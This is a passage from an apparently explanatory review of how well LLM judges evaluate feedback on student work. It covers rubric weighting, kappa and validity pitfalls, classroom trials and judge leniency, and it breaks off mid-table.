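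Criteria with similar names can also differ. For coverage, one rubric requires feedback to identify at least one flaw, while another requires it to identify the biggest. A third, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Koutcheme and colleagues (2024), has separate criteria for finding every problem, finding at least one and not inventing any. Feedback that lists ten trivial flaws but misses the main one would do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

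### One score hides a choice of weights

Suppose a teacher rates the three invented comments from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

| Criterion | The giveaway | The hint | The warm comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Coverage of errors | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Specificity | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Guidance | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Not revealing the answer | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Tone | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The hint gets only 2 for coverage because it leads the student to the mistake without naming it. The warm comment gets 5 for specificity because it quotes the student's word. It also gets 5 for not revealing the answer, since the answer it gives is wrong.

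The best comment depends on which criteria go into the average.

| Criteria in the average | The giveaway | The hint | The warm comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3.5 | **4.0** | 3.0 |
| All except "not revealing the answer" | **4.0** | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Specificity, "not revealing the answer" and tone | 2.7 | 4.0 | **5.0** |

The first choice suits a student's first attempt, and the second suits a last one. The third ranks a false comment highest. If a judge gives only one overall rating, that rating also depends on a weighting, but one that nobody chose. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges implicitly weight criteria unequally.

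Setting the weights openly doesn't fully solve this. Chu and colleagues give specificity, helpfulness and validity a third each when they choose among several comments. They first convert each criterion's raw scores into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. For two comments whose raw scores differ by *d*, the better one's share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The validity score is a probability, so two comments can differ by at most 1, which gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The specificity score has no such limit, and a gap of 3 gives shares of 0.95 and 0.05. If two comments are equally helpful, one with a validity score of 0 still beats one with a score of 1 if it leads by more than 1 point on specificity.

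A safer rule is to reject every comment that contains a false statement, including the warm one, and rank only the rest.

### What a judge needs to see

A judge can rate tone and length from the comment alone. It also needs the student's work to rate accuracy, coverage and specificity, and it needs the answer to tell whether a comment reveals it. None of these texts show how the feedback affects the learner, so those effects have to be measured with students.

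Guidance involves all three. Anyone can see that the warm comment proposes a next step, "drop the word 'positive'", but only someone who understands the function can see that the step is wrong. Whether a student follows good advice also depends partly on the student. According to a 2023 paper by Mandouit and Hattie, which Herklotz and colleagues summarize, students weigh the expected gain against the time, effort and emotional risk.

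A positive tone is easy to produce and is a poor guide to whether feedback is accurate. In January 2024, Herklotz and colleagues studied an exam platform that gave GPT-4 the correct solutions and told it to "consistently use positive, motivating language". About 7% of GPT-4's 2,389 comments still contained errors, from small technical mistakes to misleading explanations.

A criterion's name doesn't always show what the judge checks. Chu and colleagues' validity evaluator compares the comment with the rubric's description of the score that a person gave the essay, without using the essay itself. This can catch praise for a weak essay. But a comment that wrongly says the conclusion is missing could pass if the description mentions poor organization.

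Their specificity evaluator does read the essay. Its training data rank comments by a formula that combines *P*, the share of the comment's sentences that refer to the essay, with *R*, the share of the essay's sentences that the comment refers to:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For an essay of 20 sentences, a one-sentence comment about its worst sentence has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.05, so it scores 0.10. A comment with ten sentences, each about a different sentence of the essay, scores 0.67. The formula gives higher scores to long, wide-ranging comments. But Shute warned against excessive length, and an essay rubric by Steiss and colleagues (2024) gives credit for focusing on the essential features.

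### From a judge's score to learning

Researchers often report that a judge agrees with human raters. To conclude from this that feedback with higher scores is better for students, they need three premises:

1. The judge's scores match those of human raters.
2. Human raters recognize good feedback.
3. Feedback that raters consider good improves learning.

Chehbouni and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for construct validity, their term for a measurement's validity. The examples apply these kinds of evidence to a judge that rates accuracy.

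| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible | The warm comment gets a low score |
| Content | The measure covers every relevant aspect | The judge checks praise as well as criticism |
| Convergent | The scores agree with other measures of the same quality | They match a teacher's accuracy ratings |
| Discriminant | The scores don't follow other qualities | A friendlier tone doesn't raise them |
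| Predictive | The scores predict related outcomes | Students correct more mistakes after comments with high scores |
| Hypothesis | The scores fit what researchers already know | Comments from a model that had the solution score higher |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects | Selecting comments by score doesn't harm students |

Agreement with raters, the first premise, is convergent validity, and early studies of LLM judges relied mostly on it. Chehbouni and colleagues caution that correlation with human raters can look better than it should when the raters are unsure. They add that judges tend to replace the prompt's definition of a criterion with their own, and that they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

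The second premise holds better for some questions than for others. Rashkin and colleagues had three people answer questions about each of 1,920 pieces of feedback on stories. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

| Question | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Is the suggestion specific to this story? | 0.61 |
| Would following it improve the story? | 0.40 |
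| Would it fix the biggest problem? | 0.33 |
| If the feedback calls the story perfect, is that right? | 0.15 |

People agreed most about the feature they could check by comparing the texts, and less about what would make a better story. Raters can also rate faulty feedback highly. In a blind ranking, teaching assistants gave the GPT-3.5-turbo explanations from 2023 an average rank of 2.48, almost as good as the best human author's 2.45, even though half of the GPT-3.5-turbo explanations were partly false.

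Moderate support for each premise isn't enough to support the conclusion, because correlations do not carry over from one pair of measures to the next. If the judge's scores correlate at *a* with the raters' scores, and the raters' scores correlate at *b* with learning, the correlation between the judge's scores and learning can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}$$

If the judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with the raters' scores, and the raters' scores correlate at 0.6 with learning, the correlation between the judge's scores and learning can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. For example, the judge and the raters might agree mainly because both score a friendly tone highly, while the raters' scores predict learning only because they also reflect accuracy. The judge's scores could then be unrelated to learning. When the two known correlations are equal, both must exceed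 about 0.71 to guarantee that the judge's scores correlate positively with learning.

### Trials with students

Randomized trials bear on the third premise, that good feedback improves learning. Most compare generated feedback with no feedback, and they show clearer benefits on the current task than on later ones.

Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, had 459 upper secondary students write an essay in English, a foreign language for them, and revise it. One group received feedback from GPT-3.5-turbo and the other none. Feedback improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), as measured by an automated scorer. At that size, the average student with feedback does better than about 58% of those without it. Feedback had larger effects on motivation (0.36) and positive emotions (0.34).

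The students then wrote a new essay on another topic without feedback. Chen and colleagues report a non-significant effect of 0.13 on this essay (p = 0.259). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.36, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than the one on revisions, so the result doesn't show that the benefit was gone.

*Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming* (Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2025) followed 257 first-semester students through 141 programming tasks. All the students saw the usual compiler messages, which report errors that stop a program from running. For the first 72 tasks, spread over 14 modules, half the students also got explanations from GPT-4. Nobody got these explanations for the other 69 tasks. The table shows the difference between the groups in each phase.

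| Outcome | With feedback | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Final score (0 to 1) | +0.029 (p = 0.041) | +0.016 (p = 0.402) |
| Share of tasks solved | +0.028 (p = 0.061) | +0.016 (p = 0.324) |
| Share of tasks that took unusually long | −0.098 (p = 0.002) | +0.013 (p = 0.645) |
| Share of tasks unsolved after seven or more attempts | −0.025 (p = 0.032) | +0.019 (p = 0.196) |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefits did not last. The evidence is good for time, where the change between phases is about 2.7 standard errors, but weak for the final score, where the drop from 0.029 to 0.016 is well within the margin of error. The explanations may have limited what students learned. The prompt's instructions were to give a strategy rather than corrected code, but its example strategy, adding a semicolon at the end of a particular line, nearly gave away the fix.

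A related trial by Pankiewicz and Baker (2025), which Chen and colleagues summarize, had a somewhat different result. Some of its 248 students received GPT-4o feedback on compiler errors, and 81% of them rated it very or extremely useful. On a test taken without the feedback two months after the first test, these students finished faster than the control group (27 minutes against 33) but scored no better, which their usefulness ratings would not have predicted.

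Chen and colleagues also describe a trial in which the benefit carried over to a new task. In that trial, Kinder and colleagues (2025) gave 269 trainee teachers either GPT-4 feedback on their own answers or a standard text written by experts. On a new case, the GPT-4 group justified their decisions slightly better but didn't make more correct decisions. They also wrote longer answers, which may have raised their justification scores.

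Feedback can help with some types of mistake and do harm with others. *Unpacking the Impact of Generative AI Feedback* reports that, in a university programming course, generated feedback improved performance after compiler errors but probably harmed it after failed tests, where the program runs but gives wrong results. A judge that rates a comment's wording and accuracy wouldn't detect this difference.

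Reviews of many studies leave open how AI feedback compares with human feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students and found an average advantage of 0.25 standard deviations for AI feedback, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. The interval includes both a slight disadvantage and a substantial advantage, so the result doesn't show that they are equally effective. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better* found benefits from automated writing feedback in general, but no significant effect for ChatGPT and little transfer to new writing tasks. Delikoura and colleagues reviewed 70 empirical studies and list over-reliance and weaker independent learning among the risks of using language models in education.

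Newer classroom studies mostly measure how quickly students solve the current problem. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) compared three feedback formats with compiler output alone. Students reached correct solutions faster with all three, and the diagnostic format also reduced the number of attempts. Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, randomly varied whether students saw hints in words, failing test cases or no AI feedback. Because only incorrect submissions triggered feedback, they describe their results as associations, not causal effects. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a randomized comparison that measured learning gains and found no significant difference between a tutor that knew the course context, a general chatbot and no AI. That comparison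 had only 33 students, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Meyer, Zhou, Pankiewicz and Kinder all used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Better models may produce larger effects. But even a large benefit over no feedback wouldn't show that higher-scoring comments help more than lower-scoring ones.

Trials that compare different sources of feedback come closer to testing this, but their results conflict. *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* found that students in a Java course rated the instructor's feedback as more useful and also improved more with it, so the ratings matched the results. In Santos (2024), GPT-4's explanations of errors had looked promising on artificial benchmarks, but students fixed their programs faster with them than with ordinary compiler messages in only one of six tasks. Explanations written by people worked better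 than both.

The most direct test would be to have a judge score several comments on each student's work, give each student a high-scoring or low-scoring comment at random, and then measure how well the student does on a new task without feedback.

### Scoring the consequences

Chu and colleagues ran a version of this test without students. GPT-5.1 wrote eight comments on each aspect of an essay, and their trained evaluators picked the best and the worst. Two very small language models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, then revised the essay using either the best or the worst comments, and a scoring model measured the improvement. Essays improved more when the revision used the higher-scoring comments. Education experts compared 300 pairs of revised essays and preferred the one based on the higher-scoring comments 70.3% of the time. When GPT-5.1 picked the comments instead, the ones it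 ranked highest did not consistently lead to larger improvements than the ones it ranked lowest.

This is predictive evidence, which agreement with raters can't provide, but it concerns revision rather than learning. Chu and colleagues chose small models because they write poorly and have room to improve, and they acknowledge that the method needs testing with real students. A model reads every comment and revises in response, which students often don't. The study also compares the best of eight comments with the worst, which gives a larger difference than comparing the best with a typical one would.

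A revision test also favors feedback that does the work for the student. Suppose a small model revises the answer "It counts the positive numbers in the list." After the warm comment, it writes "It counts the numbers in the list", which is still wrong, so the test detects the false advice. After the giveaway, it only has to copy the correct answer. After the hint, it has to work out what the function returns for [5, 2], and it may fail. The giveaway would score higher, though the hint leaves a student more to learn. The same could happen with essays if a comment supplies a better paragraph.

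Rashkin and colleagues instead asked raters, "Would following the suggestion improve the story?" To answer, raters have to consider the result of the change, not just whether the comment sounds sensible. To get a firmer standard, the researchers also planted faults in 326 stories by swapping two neighboring sentences, deleting a sentence, or translating the story into German and back ten times. Raters then saw the original story and judged whether the feedback would fix the fault.

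The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for the two strongest models tested, both of which are now old.

| Question | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Is the suggestion specific to this story? | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Would following it improve the story? | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Would it fix the biggest problem? | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Would it repair the planted fault? | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Both models look nearly perfect if judged on specificity alone. Across all eight models in the study, feedback on stories with a deleted sentence scored 0.37 for repairing the fault, compared with 0.58 for stories damaged by translation. A deleted sentence leaves no faulty text to criticize, so a model has to understand what the story needs to notice that something is missing.

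## How closely judges agree with human raters of feedback

LLM judges tend to agree with people about whether feedback contains something, such as advice on a next step, but less about how good it is. An overall agreement figure can hide this difference. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges with human raters on 16 criteria. In its 2026 version, the judges come close to human agreement overall but barely beat chance on content quality.

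### Sixteen criteria and four judges

| Group | Scale | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Content quality | 0 to 2 | Alignment with goals, specificity, motivational tone, strengths, weaknesses, clarity |
| Educational effectiveness | Present or absent | Goal, current progress, next step; feedback on the task, process, self-regulation and self |
| Hallucinations | Present or absent | Contradicts the assignment or submission, contradicts itself, contradicts known facts |

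The seven criteria for educational effectiveness are Hattie and Timperley's three questions and four levels.

Eight OpenAI and Google models wrote 25 comments each on computer science assignments. To protect students' privacy, the coursework was an imitation of real coursework, with assignments written by o3-pro and submissions by o4-mini. Three researchers each labelled the same 16 comments, discussed their disagreements and then divided the remaining 184 among themselves. The judges were GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and o3-pro, which OpenAI released between April and June 2025. For each comment, every judge read the assignment, the submission, the comment and the rubric, and returned all 16 labels for that comment.

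The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels. The last row shows how well the human coders agreed on the 16 shared comments.

| Judge | Overall | Content quality | Educational effectiveness | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.013 | 0.517 | 0.115 |
| o4-mini | 0.607 | 0.074 | 0.464 | 0.145 |
| o3 | 0.603 | 0.012 | 0.483 | 0.300 |
| o3-pro | 0.608 | 0.008 | 0.476 | 0.308 |
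| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on labels | 0.686 | 0.315 | 0.457 | 0.362 |
| Human coders (average) | 0.655 | 0.485 | 0.464 | 0.704 |

Adding labelled examples to the prompt barely changed the overall average (0.604 without, 0.603 with), and agreement on content quality stayed between −0.02 and 0.08. But the examples raised o3-pro's kappa for detecting hallucinations from 0.308 to 0.430.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task, helped much more with content quality. Training GPT-4.1 on 100 comments with their human labels raised its kappa for content quality from 0.013 to 0.315. Qian and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 45 comments for which coders had explained their labels. This lowered its overall kappa to 0.566, and combining both kinds of training data lowered it to 0.532.

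Both judges trained with explanations seem to have given every comment the same content rating. Each had an accuracy of 67.5%, a kappa of 0.000 and an F1 score of 0.269. F1 combines two rates for each possible rating: how often the judge is right when it gives that rating, and how many of the comments that deserve it the judge finds. If a judge always gives the most common rating and is right 67.5% of the time, its F1 is 0.806 for that rating and 0 for the other two, so the average is

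$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2 \times 0.675 \times 1}{0.675 + 1} \approx 0.269$$

The judges that relied on prompting alone matched the human content ratings only 59% to 66% of the time. Always giving the most common human rating would have been more accurate than any of these judges.

These results don't show that explanations are harmful. Only 45 examples had explanations, and they were unusual because Qian and colleagues had asked for explanations where a label was hard to decide, especially for hallucinations. The judge also had to learn to write a longer answer.

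### Why the overall kappa is so high

The prompted judges have overall kappas of about 0.60, higher than their kappas in any of the three groups. Pooling criteria can cause this when some features are common and others are rare.

Suppose an LLM judge and a teacher each check the same 100 comments for a next step and for a self-contradiction. Ninety of the comments contain a next step, and ten contain a self-contradiction. The judge marks each feature as present about as often as it occurs, but picks the comments at random.

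| Criterion | Both yes | Only judge yes | Only teacher yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| Self-contradiction | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 82% | 0 |
| Both pooled | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 82% | 0.64 |

On each criterion, chance alone produces 82% agreement, so kappa is 0. In the pooled data, half of all verdicts are "yes", and the formula expects chance agreement of only 50%:

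$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.64$$

The judge gets credit for knowing that next steps are common and self-contradictions are rare. It can't tell which comments contain either.

The same effect explains how a judge that apparently gave every comment the same content rating could have an overall kappa of 0.566. It also affects the comparison with human coders. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on labels alone has a higher overall kappa than they do (0.686 against 0.655), but a lower one in all three groups.

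The group kappas probably pool their criteria in the same way, so the figures near 0.5 for educational effectiveness may also be too high. Calculating kappa separately for each criterion avoids the problem. In the invented example, the two separate kappas average 0.

### A weak human baseline

The human coders' kappas are imprecise because they come from only 16 comments. Those comments also seem to have had a more even mix of ratings than the ones used to test the judges. On content quality, the coders had an accuracy of 65.9% and a kappa of 0.485, while o4-mini, with examples in its prompt, had an accuracy of 65.7% but a kappa of only 0.077. These figures imply chance agreement of about 34% for the coders and 63% for o4-mini, so part of the gap in kappa may reflect the mix of ratings rather than the raters' skill. The improvement from fine-tuning is firmer evidence that the prompted judges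 missed something, because the fine-tuned and prompted judges were tested on the same comments.

Another problem with the hallucination results is that coders could look at labels and explanations from o3 and o3-pro while labelling, though the coders made the final decisions. These two models had the highest kappas for hallucinations of the four prompted judges. They may be better at finding false statements, or their output may have influenced the human labels they were tested against.

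### Ratings that rise and fall together

Many of the criteria were correlated in the human labels, so a comment that scored well on one tended to score well on others. The fine-tuned judge's labels for different criteria were nearly independent of each other.

Qian and colleagues suggest that the human pattern is a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every rating. A coder who likes the tone of the warm comment might also rate its advice too highly. If so, the judge's separate ratings are an advantage, especially for finding false statements in friendly feedback.

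But the qualities may really depend on one another. Praise is less useful if the student's work lacks the strength it mentions, as is specific advice that has little to do with the assignment. A judge that checks each criterion alone would miss these connections. Feedback on process and self-regulation went together with other teaching qualities in the human labels but not in the judge's.

This comparison can't show which interpretation is right, because the coders labelled 200 comments and the judge's correlations come from 2,000 others. On those 2,000, the judge's average content scores for the ten models that wrote the feedback ranged from 91 to 99 out of 100. If nearly every comment gets the top score for specificity, the scores vary too little to show a correlation with anything else. Running the judge on the 200 comments that people labelled would be a fairer test.

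### Other tests on code and essays

An early test shows the same differences between criteria. *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with one expert's on feedback that GPT-3.5 had written for 150 help requests in a beginners' programming course.

| Criterion | Expert said yes | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
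| Mentions every real problem | 82 of 150 | 75% | 0.48 |
| Mentions at least one real problem | 127 of 150 | 85% | 0.22 |
| Invents no problems | 78 of 150 | 71% | 0.40 |

The criterion with the highest raw agreement has the lowest kappa, because the expert said yes to most of the comments. The published figures for this criterion also conflict. According to them, GPT-4 said yes 127 times and found all 127 comments that deserved a yes. That would make it right every time, but the reported figure is 85%.

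GPT-4 did much better at checking form. In preliminary tests, it made no mistakes in spotting unwanted content, such as a model solution that the prompt had forbidden. GPT-4 has to find the problems itself before it can judge whether feedback mentions them all. Koutcheme and colleagues concluded that such a judge could help compare prompts or models across many comments, alongside human ratings, but shouldn't decide whether a single comment is fit to send.

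Agreement also varies greatly between models. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (Stahl, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) used two small models to rate the helpfulness of essay feedback from 1 to 10. Twelve people rated 24 of the feedback texts. The correlation with human ratings of helpfulness was 0.61 for Mistral 7B and −0.10 for the larger Llama 2 13B. With 24 texts, the 95% confidence interval for Mistral's correlation runs from about 0.27 to 0.81. Mistral's scores correlated much less with ratings of whether the feedback explained the student's errors (0.27).

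The problem remains with newer models. Chu and colleagues had three education experts choose the better of two comments on an essay, separately for each criterion. The table shows how often each judge agreed with them in January 2026. The figures for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are from their best prompts, which included examples and asked for reasoning.

| Judge | Specificity | Helpfulness | Validity |
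|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 61.5% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3 3B, fine-tuned | 82.0% | 86.4% | 83.5% |

The results for helpfulness are worse than they look next to the 50% expected from random guessing, because one of the two possible answers seems to have been correct much more often than the other. The fine-tuned Llama's accuracy of 86.4% and kappa of 0.62 imply chance agreement of about 64%, which fits a split of roughly three to one. With that split, always giving the more common answer would have been more accurate than either GPT-5.1 or Gemini.

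The fine-tuned judges learned from tens of thousands of examples, many of them generated by models. The Llama judges agreed with the experts less often, 64% to 67% of the time, when they were trained on general data instead of data about feedback.

### High agreement on the type of feedback

Judges do better when they only have to identify what a comment is about. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) sorted comments into seven types, such as praise, mistakes and requests for more detail. Three people labelled 100 teacher comments. A Gemini Flash model with 85 examples in its prompt had a kappa of 0.77 with their majority label, while pairs of people had kappas of 0.68 to 0.72. The paper calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3 Flash in another.

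Gemini's higher kappa doesn't show that it was better than the people, because a majority label is more accurate than a single person's. Suppose three people each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 86% of the time, make errors independently and see equal numbers of both answers. Any two of them will have a kappa of 0.52. Their majority is right 94.7% of the time, so a judge that is also right 86% of the time will have a higher kappa with the majority:

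$$(2 \times 0.86 - 1) \times (2 \times 0.947 - 1) \approx 0.64$$

A judge can appear better than the human raters when it is only as good as each of them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on code summaries and descriptions of code changes, found that combined labels often make judges seem to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree. It therefore also compares the judges with a matched human baseline.

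A high kappa also doesn't guarantee the right conclusions. Almousa and colleagues checked Gemini on another set of about 400 teacher comments, comparing those given to students with higher and lower grades. The table shows the share of each type of feedback.

| Type and labeller | Higher grades | Lower grades | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, human labels | 30.9% | 24.6% | 6.3 points |
| Praise, Gemini's labels | 40.5% | 24.7% | 15.8 points |
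| Mistakes, human labels | 16.4% | 22.8% | −6.4 points |
| Mistakes, Gemini's labels | 15.3% | 16.1% | −0.8 points |

Gemini more than doubled the difference in praise and nearly erased the difference in comments on mistakes. Almousa and colleagues still count this as the same pattern because the differences go in the same direction.

The study used Gemini's labels to compare teachers with six models that write feedback. In the composition course, praise made up 27% of the teacher's comments on first drafts and 85% on final drafts. Five types of teacher feedback changed significantly at both stages of drafting, compared with three for the best model, Mistral 24B. The models wrote almost no praise on any draft, perhaps partly because the prompt asked for one short "constructive feedback comment" and told them not to list strengths and weaknesses.

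### Results from tutoring in late 2026

Several recent studies of AI tutors report high agreement, though their tests differ in how demanding they are.

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) compares four judges with the majority vote of three people on 200 mathematics tutoring dialogues. GPT-5-mini had a kappa of 0.85 on the 100 clearer dialogues and 0.74 on the 100 borderline ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had kappas of 0.91 and 0.87. The people agreed less with each other, with average kappas of 0.51 and 0.55. Comparing the judges with a majority vote explains some of this gap, but probably not all of it. In the example above, where people had a kappa of 0.52 with each other, we would expect an equally good judge to have a kappa of about 0.64 with the majority.

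In *SocraticRepair* (2026), a computer science student rated 40 replies from a programming tutor. The judge's kappa with the student was 0.83 for whether the tutor gave away the answer too early and 0.81 for technical correctness, but 0.66 for whether the feedback adapted to the learner. With only one human rater, we can't tell whether the judge was worse at rating adaptation or whether people would also disagree about it.

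Some of the highest agreement figures come from data that researchers also used to improve the instructions. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) refined its rubric over four rounds of discussion on 180 tutor replies. On the same replies, agreement between the judge and people ranged from 0.79 for actionable advice to 1.00 for tone. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) rewrote its prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro until agreement with human labels was high, with an average kappa of 0.86. Careful definitions can produce high agreement, but agreement may be lower on new data.

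None of the judges named in these studies is among the strongest models of late 2026. Those stronger models may find more errors in students' work, but how closely they agree with human raters on what makes feedback helpful also depends on how closely the raters agree with each other.

### When people disagree

If people don't agree on a criterion, a judge's low agreement with them is hard to interpret. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), Scarlatos and colleagues had two university students score tutor replies from 1 to 10 at 50 points in mathematics dialogues. The students' scores correlated with each other at only 0.15, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at an average of 0.27.

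By itself, 0.27 suggests a poor judge. But suppose each student's score is the true quality of the reply plus random error, with equally large errors for both students. Even a perfect judge would then have a limited correlation with either student:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$$

On this assumption, GPT-4o reached about 70% of the maximum. But the maximum is very uncertain. The students scored 150 replies, three at each of the 50 points, and with that many replies a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with anything from about 0 to 0.30. The calculation also assumes that there is one true quality to measure. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that the students may have cared about different parts of the rubric. If so, no single score could match both students' ratings.

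Experienced raters disagree too. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers judged feedback on essays by learners of English. Their agreement on whether the feedback was comprehensible, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.18 for elementary learners and 0.39 for upper-intermediate learners. For advanced learners, every teacher judged all the feedback comprehensible, and the study reports no agreement value. A missing or low value can therefore mean either that raters disagree or that they gave nearly all the same answers, so it helps to publish the counts of each answer as well.

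A better judge could agree less with human raters if those raters make mistakes, a point *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) makes about scoring students' answers. In that study, human raters reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics.

To tell a bad judge from a vague criterion, researchers can first check the judge on comments that several people independently agree about. If it gets many of these wrong, human disagreement is a poor explanation for its mistakes. Where people disagree, asking them to explain their choices can show whether someone missed an error or whether they want different things from feedback.

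### Why consistency is not agreement

A consistent judge can still be wrong, as Qwen 3 8B often was in the tests by Norman and colleagues. Some teams check consistency to avoid collecting human labels, but this doesn't show whether the judge's verdicts are correct.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they agree with people. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compares three judges with 12 people on explanations of why programs failed. The judges agreed well with people on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful action, but they passed about 90% of explanations on brevity, while people passed 58%. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which concerns safety rather than feedback, judges were fairly consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other, and when two judges keep giving opposite verdicts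 on the same text, at least one is consistently wrong.

Other teams borrow statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed to study exams. One of these, KR-20, measures whether the items on a test tend to go together. For *K* yes-or-no items with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ between them, a standardized version is

$$\frac{K\bar{r}}{1 + (K - 1)\bar{r}}$$

KR-20 doesn't compare the judge's verdicts with the correct ones. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so the low value isn't evidence that Claude was an unreliable judge.

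KR-20 depends heavily on the answers being scored. With ten items and an average correlation of 0.098 between items, the formula gives 0.52 even if the judge makes no errors. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

For feedback, KR-20 could be higher for a less accurate judge. A halo effect makes ratings on different criteria rise and fall together, which raises KR-20. A judge that rates each criterion correctly would get a low value if the qualities are independent.

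Zhu recommends calculating the same statistic on the correct labels to see what a perfect judge would score on the same material. Researchers have to vary the prompt's wording to find out whether it affects a judge's verdicts, and they need correct labels to find out how often those verdicts are right.

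## Leniency toward wrong feedback

A lenient judge accepts feedback that people reject. Unlike random error, leniency favors one verdict, so it doesn't average out over repeated runs.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use a simple model to separate a judge's ability from its leniency. The judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it says "correct" with probability $P_+$, whether or not the answer is correct. A judge that guesses evenly has a $P_+$ of 0.5, and one that accepts everything it can't assess has a $P_+$ of 1. On trivia answers, $P_+$ was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, while JudgeLM 7B, at 0.19, leaned toward rejection. These judges had reference answers to compare with, which makes the task much easier than checking feedback.

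### Fourteen models judge each other's feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, October 2025) tests for leniency in judgments of feedback itself. It uses 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students wrote for 69 assignments. Fourteen models, the newest being Gemini 2.5 Pro, each corrected every program and commented on the mistakes. All 14 then judged all the comments, including their own. GPT-4's comments already had human labels, and labelling the comments of five more models took about 200 hours.

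| Writer | Valid comments | Invalid comments | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 788 | 123 | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 833 | 40 | 95.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,142 | 88 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 953 | 66 | 93.5% |
| Qwen Coder Plus | 830 | 64 | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 974 | 72 | 93.1% |

The standard for "valid" is low here. The label covers 755 comments that proposed better coding style or similar improvements, and 145 that added nothing essential, such as an explanation of the code. Of the 453 invalid comments, 362 made a wrong suggestion and 91 referred to code not in the student's program. By this standard, the giveaway would be valid and the warm comment invalid.

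The judges saw the assignment, the student's program, its test results and the writer's corrected program, and they had to list the student's mistakes before labelling the comments. Even with this help, most judges had a true positive rate (TPR) above 96% and a true negative rate (TNR) below 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, but also the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Only 2% of the invalid comments were caught by all 14 judges, and 26% were missed by all of them (29% according to a figure caption in the paper).

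Some newer judges are lenient too. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored the correctness of a student policy assistant's answers at 1.44 out of 2 on average, while human raters gave 1.24. Its kappa with the human raters was 0.14. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges on computer tasks, every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as a success. The judges differed in overall leniency, though, and GPT-5.2 was among the stricter ones.

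### What leniency does to a pass rate

A judge's pass rate combines the valid comments that it passes and the invalid ones that it misses. If *g* is the true share of valid comments,

$$\text{pass rate} = g \times \text{TPR} + (1 - g) \times (1 - \text{TNR})$$

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 scores two writers.

| | 92.5% valid | 60% valid |
|---|---|---|
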